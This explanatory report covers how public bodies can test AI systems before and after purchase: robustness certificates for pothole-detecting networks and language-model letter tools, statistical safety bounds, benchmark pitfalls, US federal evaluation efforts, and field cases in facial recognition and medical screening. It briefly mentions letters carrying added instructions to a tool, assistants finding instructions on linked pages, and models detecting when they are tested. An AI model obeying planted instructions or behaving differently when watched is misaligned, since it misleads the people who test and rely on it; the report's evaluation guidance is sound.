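Two networks can have the same test score and fail in different conditions. Suppose one recognises potholes by the dark shadow along the rim and another by the broken edge of the asphalt. Both are 96% accurate on sunny test photographs. The shadows disappear under an overcast sky, so only the second network still finds the potholes.

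D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Many networks can be equally accurate, and the training data and test score don't determine which of them the training procedure will produce. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, and compared them on tests designed to expose particular weaknesses. Whether the networks handled images, medical scans, text or health records, those with similar ordinary test scores performed differently on these tests.

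Shift doesn't always make results vary much more between training runs. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on real shifts, reports an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6% under shift and 2.0% without it, excluding two datasets with small subgroups. Its training data usually come from several places, and it uses photographs or texts from another place to choose the final version, which may explain the smaller effect. The city can ask whether the supplier trained the network on several cities and chose the final version using data from a city outside the training set.

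Certified robustness can vary greatly from one training run to the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness between networks trained with ten different sets of starting numbers, and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. It cites a study of 50 ImageNet networks in which ordinary accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. If a supplier retrains its network with the same data and settings, the new version may therefore have similar accuracy but very different certified accuracy. The city needs new proofs and a new local test after retraining, even if the supplier says nothing has changed.

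### How to build a local test set

A local test set should resemble the photographs the system will receive in use. The city could mount cameras on a few lorries several months before it chooses a supplier, and select streets and times at random. Photographs from residents' complaints are not a substitute, because people tend to report large potholes in good light. If the bidders use different cameras, the city should mount them side by side so that every system is tested on the same streets in the same weather.

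Photographs of the same street tend to succeed or fail together. With n photographs in total, m per street and a correlation of r between results from the same street, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent photographs. If the city takes 2,000 photographs, ten on each street, and r is 0.3, they are worth only about 540. It would learn more from 2,000 streets with one photograph each.

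Random sampling finds few examples of rare conditions. If rain at night accounts for 2% of the lorries' photographs, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 40. The city can instead include 400 in the 2,000 and give them a weight of 2% in the overall result. If the error rate is 15% in rain at night and 4% in other conditions, the overall rate is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 4% ≈ 4.2%. Without the weights, the 2,000 photographs would overstate the error rate at 6.2%.

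Some conditions won't occur in time to be tested. ISO's draft of Part 3 lists four ways to obtain test data: selecting existing examples, generating new ones, finding pairs that differ only in the condition of interest, and transforming normal examples. For snow, the city could ask a colder town for photographs, or add artificial snow to ordinary photographs and report those results separately. If it can do neither, it should record snow as untested and send inspectors out when it snows.

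Pairs are especially useful for finding the cause of a failure. If the system does worse at night, the cause could be the darkness or the streets that the lorries visit then. *AegisBench* could not separate such causes when it checked real night pictures, because it had no daytime pictures of the same scenes. A city can photograph the same street at noon and after dark, before anyone repairs it.

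The labels need a written rule, such as "deeper than 40 mm and wider than 150 mm", taken from the city's repair policy. A photograph often doesn't show the depth of a hole, so inspectors should measure a random sample on the street, including places where nobody saw a defect in the picture. Two inspectors should label each photograph independently, without seeing the system's answer, and a third can decide when they disagree.

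Overall agreement between inspectors can be misleading when potholes are rare. Two people who each write "defect" on a random 2% of photographs, without looking at them, would agree about 96% of the time. A better measure is the share of photographs labelled "defect" by both inspectors, out of those labelled "defect" by at least one. If that share is low, the city should improve the rule before blaming any network.

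The city also has to control who has copies of the secret test photographs. They could leak through the company that runs the cameras during the collection, if it or a partner later bids, or through an open-data portal where another department publishes street photographs. The city can give every bidder the labelling rule and the list of conditions along with the practice photographs. Before the bids arrive, it can also publish a hash of the secret test set and its labels. If a losing bidder later complains that the city changed the photographs to favour a rival, the laboratory can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

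When the supplier runs the network remotely, it receives the city's photographs as soon as the test begins, so the city needs new ones to test the next version. It makes sense to leave the cameras running after the first test, which also gives the city photographs from the seasons it missed.

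## Can robustness certificates cover services built on large language models?

The city's housing office also wants to buy a tool that sends each letter about housing benefit to the right team and writes a short summary for the caseworker. The bidders build their tools on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write an answer, such a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

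One bidder describes its tool as "certified robust". For the road photographs, that could at least mean that the label stays the same for every picture within distance e of the original, but it is hard to say what the distance should be for letters.

### One changed word can reverse a letter

"I have not received my payment" and "I have now received my payment" differ by one letter but call for opposite responses. "The money still hasn't come" means the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it.

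The usual distance between two texts is the number of positions at which their words differ. The reversed sentence is therefore at distance 1. The paraphrase has five words instead of six, so its distance is undefined. If deleted words also counted, its distance would be 6.

A certificate that the tool gives the same answer after any change of one word would be evidence of a fault, because the tool would have to give the same answer when "now" replaces "not". The photographs didn't have this problem, because a change of one grey level never turns a pothole into sound road. Researchers often avoid the problem by allowing only replacements with a similar meaning, but the certificate's value then depends on the list of replacements.

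A summary is also harder to certify than the label given to a sorted letter, because many different wordings can be correct. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which is about attackers who tamper with training data, explains why certificates designed for labels don't work for generated text. Changing one token alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it. Strict stability also counts any change to the first word as a failure, so "The claim qualifies for €80" would fail if the original answer was "You are entitled to €80". Most certificates for text therefore cover either a label or the probability that an answer obeys a rule.

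### Proofs for a list of synonyms

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) aims to prove that a classifier keeps the correct label when any of the words in a text change to synonyms from a fixed list. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A word's "synonyms" are the words with the nearest embeddings, within a set Euclidean distance. One calculation covers every combination of substitutions. With eight synonyms for each word, a 20-word text has 9²⁰ possible versions, or about 12 billion billion.

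The calculation limits how steeply the output can change and how quickly that slope can itself change. For a single input value that moves by δ, the limit is

change in output ≤ M × δ + ½ × T × δ²

where M is the largest slope and T the largest curvature in the permitted range. With M = 2, T = 4 and δ = 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. Since M already limits the slope over the whole range, 0.2 alone would be a valid limit, and the second term can only weaken the guarantee. The benefit of the method presumably comes from training, which penalises both M and T and so produces a smoother network. On a collection of texts from Yahoo, Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that limits only the slope.

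The method was derived for LSTMs and CNNs, two older network designs. Large language models generally use a different design, the transformer, so a bidder could not apply these proofs to its assistant without adapting them.

The synonym list also needs checking. "Increase" and "decrease" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close together. If the list treats them as synonyms, a tool would score better for ignoring the difference. Bouri and colleagues add that many certification methods assume, often unrealistically, that the defender knows the attacker's list. The housing office should ask to see the list and have a caseworker read part of it.

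### Votes over altered letters

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of an input, only requires running the model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the reason to prefer it for large models. For text, the noisy copies have some words hidden or replaced.

Consider a tool that shortens each letter to 20 words and makes many copies, each of which keeps two of the words and hides the rest. If a resident changes d of the 20 words, a copy is affected only when at least one changed word is among the two that it keeps. The probability of this is

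Δ = 1 − C(20 − d, 2) / C(20, 2)

where C(a, 2) is the number of ways to choose two things from a. With only two possible labels, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify the winning label if

p − γ × Δ > 0.5

Here p is a lower confidence bound on the winning label's share of the vote. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how stable the result is when the program fills the hidden positions with similar words.

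| Words changed | Δ | Share of the vote needed if γ = 1 | Share needed if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 69.5% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 86.8% | 68.4% |
| 6 | 0.52 | impossible | 76.1% |
| 10 | 0.76 | impossible | 88.2% |

With 90% of the vote, the certificate covers four changed words if γ is 1 and ten if γ is 0.5. A bidder could more than double its certified radius by assuming a smaller γ, so the city should ask for the value of γ and the proof that it is large enough.

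A more basic difficulty is that the formula for Δ relies on hidden words having no effect on the copy, but Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with synonyms. If the program replaces a hidden "refused" with "rejected" and a hidden "approved" with "accepted", the copy still depends on the hidden word. A bidder that uses this method should have to explain why its bound still holds. The certified radius also counts changes to the shortened text, not to the letter. A language model shortens the letter, and a change in the letter could affect which words it keeps.

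As with the photographs, the certificate applies only to the vote, so with 1,000 copies per letter, the delivered tool would have to run the model 1,000 times for each letter. A bidder that quotes a low price per letter has probably not planned for these runs.

Residents can also add words instead of changing them, such as a last line telling the tool to mark the letter as urgent. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes earlier work that certifies models against added text by randomly deleting tokens. The certified radius can be very large when the text is added at the end, but the certified accuracy depends closely on how well a detector works on the original text. Such a certificate could support a claim about a filter for suspicious letters, but not a claim that letters reach the right team.

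For a housing office, ordinary variation may matter more than attacks. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that unmodified models can be certified to a limited extent for some tasks, and that a correction called debiasing raises the share of certified examples. When the researchers altered the certified examples, the models still reached almost 100% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label). Results for uncertified examples differed significantly. If that holds for the city's letters, the tool could send certified letters straight to a team and leave the others to a clerk.

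### How often does the tool break a rule?

The housing office mostly wants to know how often the tool will fail on next month's letters, not how it handles altered copies of one letter. *Lumos* (2025) describes statistical certificates for this kind of question. In one example, a system must respond safely with a probability of at least 0.99 to prompts (the text the model receives) from a defined distribution. The tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval.

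Estimating the share of acceptable responses from a sample requires only query access, so it works for a model of any size. If 990 of 1,000 sampled responses are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%, which is not enough to establish the required 99%.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the supplier drew its prompts. If the supplier generated them from templates, the interval covers prompts of that kind, not the letters that residents write. As with the road conditions, an overall figure can also hide bad results for a small group, such as letters in Turkish.

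A person or a model also has to judge which responses are acceptable. Reading 1,000 summaries takes a caseworker days, so suppliers often use a second language model instead. If that model fails to flag half of the bad summaries, a true failure rate of 2% looks like 1%, and a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

Rare failures need a different approach. If one particular prompt makes the tool reveal another resident's address in one run out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of finding no leak. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 0.3%, and the lower bound would be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling typically gives this uninformative lower bound, and introduces a method that gets a better one by steering the model towards harmful outputs.

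Such a bound can still be rigorous because the model assigns a probability to every token. In the simplest case, the tester finds one bad answer and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. If the product is 0.00001, the tool gives a bad answer to that prompt at least once in 100,000 runs on average. A lower bound may give a buyer enough reason to reject a tool, but it can't show that the tool is safe.

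*BEAVER* (2025) calculates, without sampling, lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt satisfies a rule, such as "contains no address". Partway through the calculation, for example, the program may have found that responses with a total probability of 97% satisfy the rule and 1% break it, with 2% still unresolved. The true figure then lies between 97% and 99%. If the city requires 95%, the prompt counts as safe. If it requires 99.5%, the prompt counts as risky. If it requires 98%, the program must resolve more responses before the prompt can be classified.

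This is the closest equivalent to the proofs for photographs, but it covers only one prompt, and a resident who words the same request differently creates another. The tester also needs the token probabilities and a rule that a program can check. A program might be able to check "contains no address", but it cannot check "is a fair summary". Both methods also depend on the model's settings, such as temperature. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, so a bound for one temperature does not apply to another.

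### Typing errors, links and repeated runs

Behavioural tests need far fewer resources. In one kind, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. The draft of Part 3 suggests swapping neighbouring letters or adding randomly generated web addresses to the end of social media texts (ISO). It also describes a test in which the change *should* matter. The tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a program that rates the writer's mood does not become much less confident that the mood is positive.

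None of these tests requires correct labels, because the tester only compares two outputs. The city could run 5,000 old letters through the tool in an afternoon. But like the stability formula, the tests don't show whether the answers are right, so the city also needs an accuracy test. It should adapt the tests to the tool, because an assistant that opens links might find instructions on the page, while links are irrelevant to a program that only sorts text.

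For summaries, "the same output" needs a definition. The city could check whether both summaries contain the same amount, deadline and request, and ignore differences in wording.

A pass rate is hard to interpret if the tool can give different answers for the same letter. Suppose a tool chooses between two teams and picks the right one in 90% of runs. Two runs on the same unaltered letter will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so a typing-error test would show an 18% failure rate even if typing errors had no effect. Testers can correct for this by running each original letter twice and comparing that disagreement rate with the rate for altered letters.

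Two tools with the same pass rate can also behave differently. Tool A always handles the same 95 out of 100 letters correctly and always fails on the other five. Tool B handles every letter correctly in 95% of runs. If the city runs each letter ten times, tool A gets all ten runs right for 95 letters, while tool B does so for about 60. Resending a letter that tool A fails on doesn't help the resident. Tool B may treat two residents who send identical letters differently, which a public body may find harder to defend.

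Running the same letter repeatedly is no substitute for testing more letters. It makes sense to run most letters once and a smaller number ten times, and to ask for the rates from both groups in the bid. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token, but rounding and batch size can still change the answer.

Under the draft, robustness can also come from organisational measures, such as handing over to an operator when the system detects a problem. The test can then measure how well the system detects problems. For the housing office, this means counting the letters the tool handles correctly, handles wrongly and passes to a clerk. A tool that passes on every letter makes no errors but is no use to the city.

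### Benchmark scores in a bid

A bidder may quote a benchmark score, which is a system's result on a fixed and usually public set of tasks. Even well-known benchmarks contain mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI audited widely used programming benchmarks and found many faulty tasks.

Faulty tasks add noise and can also lower the score that a correct system gets. If a fifth of the tasks reject correct solutions, a system that solves everything correctly scores 80%. A score of 88% would then be suspicious, because the system may have learned the expected answers from its training data. Differences of a few points between bidders mean little on such a test.

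A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the system gets at each task. A system that solves 60% of tasks on the first attempt would solve 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% if it had three independent attempts at each and any success counted. A bidder could truthfully report either figure, so the bid should state the number of attempts, the version of the benchmark, the date, and the tools and settings used with the model. There is also evidence that language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

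Benchmark scores can still help the city choose which five bidders to test, but a test of programming ability is weak evidence of how well a model will handle housing letters, even if every task in the test is correct.

### What government evaluators have published

A city can't easily build all of these tests, so it would help if a government body built them once for everyone. The United States has started on this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out language models. In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will create guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards.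 GSA says CAISI will also help it select and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows, and promises checklists that other agencies can use.

The housing office needs tests in real workflows, and checklists would be useful well beyond the federal government. But by late October 2026 neither the guidelines nor the checklists appeared to be public. A spokesman didn't respond when journalists asked what the scoring criteria would be and whether GSA would publish its assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Evaluation rights also depend on contracts, and GSA issued an AI policy for new ones in October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

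FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reports that agencies on the platform can rerun model evaluations as often as they like and see on a dashboard how a model performs in certain uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't. Rerunning the evaluations also helps agencies detect silent model updates. GSA has given no general advice on how often to rerun them. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that any guidance "would be kind of a platitude" until GSA understood the particular use.

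Agencies could easily misunderstand who is responsible for testing. A GSA official told them in October that GSA handles acquisition and testing so that they can "rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). But GSA's chief information officer says that each agency controls its own models and risk decisions, and that GSA only provides the tools (MeriTalk, *What GSA CIO David Shive Learned From 200 AI Prototypes*). An agency that relied on the first statement might put a model into service without testing it on its own letters. Since September, agencies have also had to pay a platform fee and usage costs, which could discourage them from repeating large tests.

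A separate NIST project, the AI Technology Evaluation, may help with unreliable benchmarks. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it will provide exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If "exclusive" means that developers can't see the data beforehand, their models can't have learned the answers.

The partnership's future is less certain than it was in March. The unit now appears under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Trump administration plans to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The same report describes the unit's role in testing the most advanced AI systems before deployment. That work may leave it less time to write checklists for offices that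 use AI for routine tasks such as sorting letters.

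## How have tested systems behaved in public services?

Few public bodies publish both pre-purchase test results and results from use, so it is hard to check whether the tests predict how systems behave in use. The best-documented cases come from police face recognition and medical imaging. They can't show how often tested systems perform worse than expected, because they are not a random sample. Suppliers have little reason to publish failures, and some of these cases became public only through an audit or a campaign group's request for documents. The evidence also consists of test reports rather than mathematical proofs, and formal certificates play only a small part in it.

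Modern face recognition generally relies on deep neural networks, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, but this doesn't confirm that every police product uses them.

### Essex Police: two tests with very different results

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. The software scores each comparison and alerts an officer if the score reaches a threshold. Essex Police began using such a system in August 2024, with an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the system's use, lists the evidence that the supplier provided during procurement. This evidence consisted of July 2022 results from tests by NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security.

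According to the supplier, both tests showed that its rate of false matches, in which the software treats two different people as the same person, varied less between demographic groups than that of most other algorithms. Even if correct, this claim did not show how many wanted people the cameras would recognise on an Essex high street. NIST publishes its test data, so a buyer could have looked there for the accuracy figures that Corsight cited. But according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support them.

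The force's list of evidence also mentions ISO/IEC 24029-1, the technical report that sets no requirements, as part of an algorithm testing service from BSI. The entry gives no result. It also names a standard on medical images for 3D printing, so it probably describes what BSI offers rather than what Corsight's algorithm achieved.

Another problem was that the threshold Essex Police had said it would use, "0.6 or above", came from a test of a different product, made by NEC, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In practice, the force used 55 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100. Each product has its own scale, so 0.6 on one is not necessarily equivalent to 60 on another.

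Two independent tests of the Corsight system followed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used police video from 2022, in which 401 people, mainly actors and extras, each walked past cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the force's vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

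| Evidence | People on the watchlist recognised at threshold 55 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory, recorded video | 89% | 1 in 57,000 expected with 1,800 photographs on the watchlist |
| Cambridge, live deployments | 50.7% | Extremely rare |
| Police use, 76 deployments | Unknown | 4 among 2,586,230 faces |

A 38-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Even if each of the 188 actors counted only once, the margin of error would be about 7 points.

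The laboratory's conditions were favourable. Every filming day was bright and sunny, and the organisers asked people not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. The watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the walks, whereas real police photographs can be years old. Even so, the system recognised 84% of people on one July day in Oxford Street and 91% a week later. Different cameras or software settings in Essex may also have contributed, but the two results alone don't show how much.

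The test was a much better guide to false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory recorded seven in 3,988 walks with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Each additional photograph is another chance of a mistaken match, so it scaled the rate in proportion:

false alert rate with N photographs ≈ (N / 180,000) × 0.17%

At the test's false-alert rate for a watchlist of 1,800 photographs, scanning 2,586,230 faces would have produced about 45 false alerts, but Essex recorded four. That prediction was rough, because all seven false alerts in the test involved the same three people. The force's watchlists may also have been shorter than 1,800 photographs. Poorer pictures could also have lowered everybody's scores, which would be less reassuring because it would reduce correct alerts as well as false ones.

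Police records can't show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody counts people who don't trigger an alert. Essex recorded 350 correct alerts. If the system recognised 89% of the people on its watchlists who passed the cameras, it missed about 43. If it recognised 50.7%, it missed about 340.

The tests also gave different results on equal treatment. Cambridge found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. The laboratory measured recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but found no statistically significant difference across its six ethnicity and gender groups. Its test included only 51 Black men and 86 white men, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the system treats the groups equally.

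Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results, then decided to keep the threshold at 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser that a threshold of 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% but raise the proportion of false alerts by 0.23%. The second figure seems to be for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, because with 18,000 the false alert rate at threshold 50 is only about 0.05%. With 1,800 photographs, the increase would be about a hundredth as large, or one extra false alert for every 43,000 people. The choice of threshold is therefore less obvious, although this doesn't show that 51 is right.

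### The police database: accurate overall, with very unequal errors

British police also use face recognition after a crime, for example to compare a picture from a shop's camera with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. This search function dates from 2013 and was upgraded in 2021. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that it commissioned an independent test in winter 2023 and mentions no earlier test of the algorithm. So this case shows what a late test can reveal, but not whether evidence from before the purchase was accurate.

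The search returned a match more than 99% of the time when the right person was in the database, but it sometimes returned somebody else when the person wasn't. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* quotes rates for this error of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. At these rates, 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would return the wrong person about 4 times if those people were all white and 990 times if they were all Black women.

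A higher threshold usually reduces such errors but also returns fewer candidates. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A test can describe an algorithm correctly at one setting while its users choose another, so the buyer has to know the error rates at the setting staff will use.

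The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigator must check every candidate, but this safeguard didn't always work. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, which found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. A match is not legal evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

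The laboratory found the differences in 2024, but the UK data protection regulator learned of them only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). By then the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm and had it independently tested. According to Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that has criticised police use of facial recognition, the inspectorate found in 2026 that the old algorithm was still in use.

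### A silent trial in breast screening

In a silent trial, a system processes real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see its output, so its mistakes don't affect anyone. The buyer can compare the output with what staff decided and with what later turned out to be true. Unlike a laboratory test, a silent trial uses the buyer's current equipment, network connections and mix of cases.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed by Google and tested in the English health service. The system gives each set of breast X-rays a score and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score is above a threshold. The research team, which included Google staff, first tested it on past images from 115,973 women at five screening services. In that test, the system detected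 more cancers than the first human reader and recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the reader.

The silent trial ran at two London services with 12 screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The team had set the threshold for each service from older images and planned to review the results after about two weeks. Software at each service detected new appointments, fetched the images, removed direct identifiers and sent the images to the system. Two human readers examined every case as usual, without seeing the system's recommendation. The team included 9,266 cases in its analysis.

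| | Service 1: system | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: system | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate with the original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Recall rate with the new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

At the second service, the system would have flagged about 70 more women per 1,000 than the first reader if it had kept its original threshold. In the team's intended workflow, a panel would examine these disagreements, so not all of these women would have had another appointment, but the panel would have had far more work.

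The team wanted the system's recall rate to be at most two points above the first reader's. The new threshold just met this target at the first service but left a gap of more than five points at the second, so one adjustment was not enough.

The earlier test did correctly predict how well the system would rank cases in the silent trial. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kelly and colleagues found an AUC of 0.98, measured for each breast, in both the earlier data and the silent trial. If every score rises by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more cases exceed a fixed threshold. A supplier could therefore truthfully report the same AUC in the laboratory and in the hospital while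 the recall rate doubled.

In the test on older images, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer. The newer machine accounted for about 4% of the women in the test, so it had little effect on the average recall rate. The researchers had set the thresholds using images from around 2016, and both the equipment and the human readers' behaviour had changed by the time of the trial.

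In Aberdeen, a commercial breast-screening tool that already carried the CE mark was tested on past screening records. At the supplier's preset threshold, it would have recalled about 48% of women, while human readers recalled about 5%. Its recall rate roughly tripled after the X-ray machines received a software upgrade, although the tool itself had not changed. Setting new thresholds for each version of the machine software lowered the rate to 13%.

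Settings can differ between sites, so a successful trial at one hospital may not predict how an AI system will perform at another. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, which is most of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found a range of software versions and image settings. It did not measure how these differences affect AI systems.

The London trial also revealed practical problems that an accuracy test would not have found. The national screening software couldn't automatically record the system's results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the system didn't provide. The system typically returned a result 18 minutes after the X-ray, compared with two days for the first human reader, but most of that advantage is lost if someone has to type in the results.

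A silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the output, because they don't see it. Such a trial would not have produced the police inspectorate's findings about uncorroborated matches. The city with the refuse lorries could run its pothole network silently for two months, but it would then need a short live trial to learn whether repair crews trust the alarms or start to ignore them.

### A kidney network that flagged every patient

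A silent trial can also expose a complete failure. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers trained a deep-learning network on ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a test set drawn at random from the original data. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe running it on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing the predictions to the doctors. The AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the network classified all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

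The researchers found that, compared with the old data, the new data had younger patients, a higher proportion of right-sided obstructions, and images that looked different. Giving the network each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail, but the new ones were PNGs, which don't. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before passing them to the network, the AUC rose to 0.85.

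The team added the new images to the training data and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, in which the AUC was 0.91. The second trial matters because the team had used the first to find and fix the fault. The network detected 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but correctly cleared only 54% of the others, and a hospital would still have to decide whether that was good enough.

A buyer's own laboratory test could miss the file-format problem if the tester converted the images first. The city could miss it too if it sent bidders exported photographs in a different format from the one the lorries' cameras used. A silent trial avoids this only if the system receives files in exactly the form it will receive them in use.

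### Do drift alarms point to real losses?

Conditions keep changing after a successful trial. Drift detection compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount. It doesn't need correct answers, so it can start on the first day. A pothole program could track the brightness and sharpness of the photographs and the share that the network flags.

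Suppose the network normally flags 6.7% of photographs and the lorries take 10,000 a week. If the photographs were independent, chance alone would rarely move the weekly figure below 6% or above 7.4%. But a wet week might push it to 9%, which would set off an alarm with those limits. Kelly and colleagues saw marked weekly variation in their trial and concluded that it makes drift difficult to detect. The city can reduce the problem by comparing wet weeks with other wet weeks, provided the reference period includes at least a few.

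An unchanged figure can also be misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show potholes, and the network flags 18 of these along with 49 photographs of sound road. Dirt then builds up on the lens, and the network flags only 12 photographs with potholes and 55 of sound road. The total is still 67, so the alarm does not go off, even though the network now misses eight potholes instead of two.

In the Toronto trial, only the change in the images explained most of the loss of accuracy. The differences in age and side were statistically significant, so a drift detector might have reported them, but adjusting for them barely helped. This gives some idea of how often a detected change explains a loss of accuracy, but it is a single case, and the researchers looked for differences because they already knew that accuracy had collapsed. In normal operation, harmless changes would probably be a larger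 share of what a detector finds.

When drops in accuracy are rare, most drift alarms can be false, just as most pothole alarms can be when potholes are rare. If accuracy falls noticeably in one week out of 50, and a detector raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of normal ones, only about a quarter of its alarms will coincide with a real drop.

None of these field studies measured that share for a system in regular use, so a supplier who promises "automatic drift detection" should have to show how often its alarms were right. The city could also measure this itself by having inspectors label 300 recent photographs after each alarm and compare the error rate with that of the acceptance test. They should do the same in a few randomly chosen weeks without an alarm, to check for accuracy losses the detector missed.

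### Correct answers that come late or never

Checking accuracy requires correct answers, and in some services these take years to arrive. A woman whose screening result was clear may develop a cancer before her next appointment, which in the UK is about three years later. Kelly and colleagues therefore followed women for 39 months in their test on past images. They could not wait that long in the silent trial, so they used the recall rate instead. This allowed them to detect within two weeks that the threshold was wrong, but they could not have used it to detect that the system was missing a particular kind of cancer.

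Small numbers of cancers further delay the detection of any decline in a tool's performance. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the screening service in South Birmingham ran a commercial tool silently for eight months, during which the human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. If a tool missed eight of 78 cancers, the measured miss rate would be about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5% to 19%. Such a service could be sure that something had changed only after a large deterioration.

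Results for smaller groups take even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a service needs 10,000 to 15,000 examinations of women in one group to measure that group's detection rate to within five points either way. At the pace of the two London services, a group that made up a tenth of the women would reach that number after about two years. National bodies can combine results from many services if the services record the same information in the same way.

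Operators of live face recognition usually never find out whether it identified people correctly. The practical solution is to send people with known identities past the cameras at regular intervals, as the Cambridge researchers did. For database searches, the problem is poor records. Police forces make more than 300,000 of these searches a year, but the police inspectorate found that they often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used them.

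The city is in a better position, since inspectors can look at the road again. But if one photograph in 50 shows a pothole and the network flags 90% of those, 1,000 unflagged photographs will contain only about two missed potholes. Starting with residents' complaints would be cheaper. When someone reports a pothole, the city can look up whether a lorry had photographed it and whether the network flagged it. Because complaints aren't representative, the city should still check a smaller random sample of unflagged photographs.

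### Repeat tests after an update

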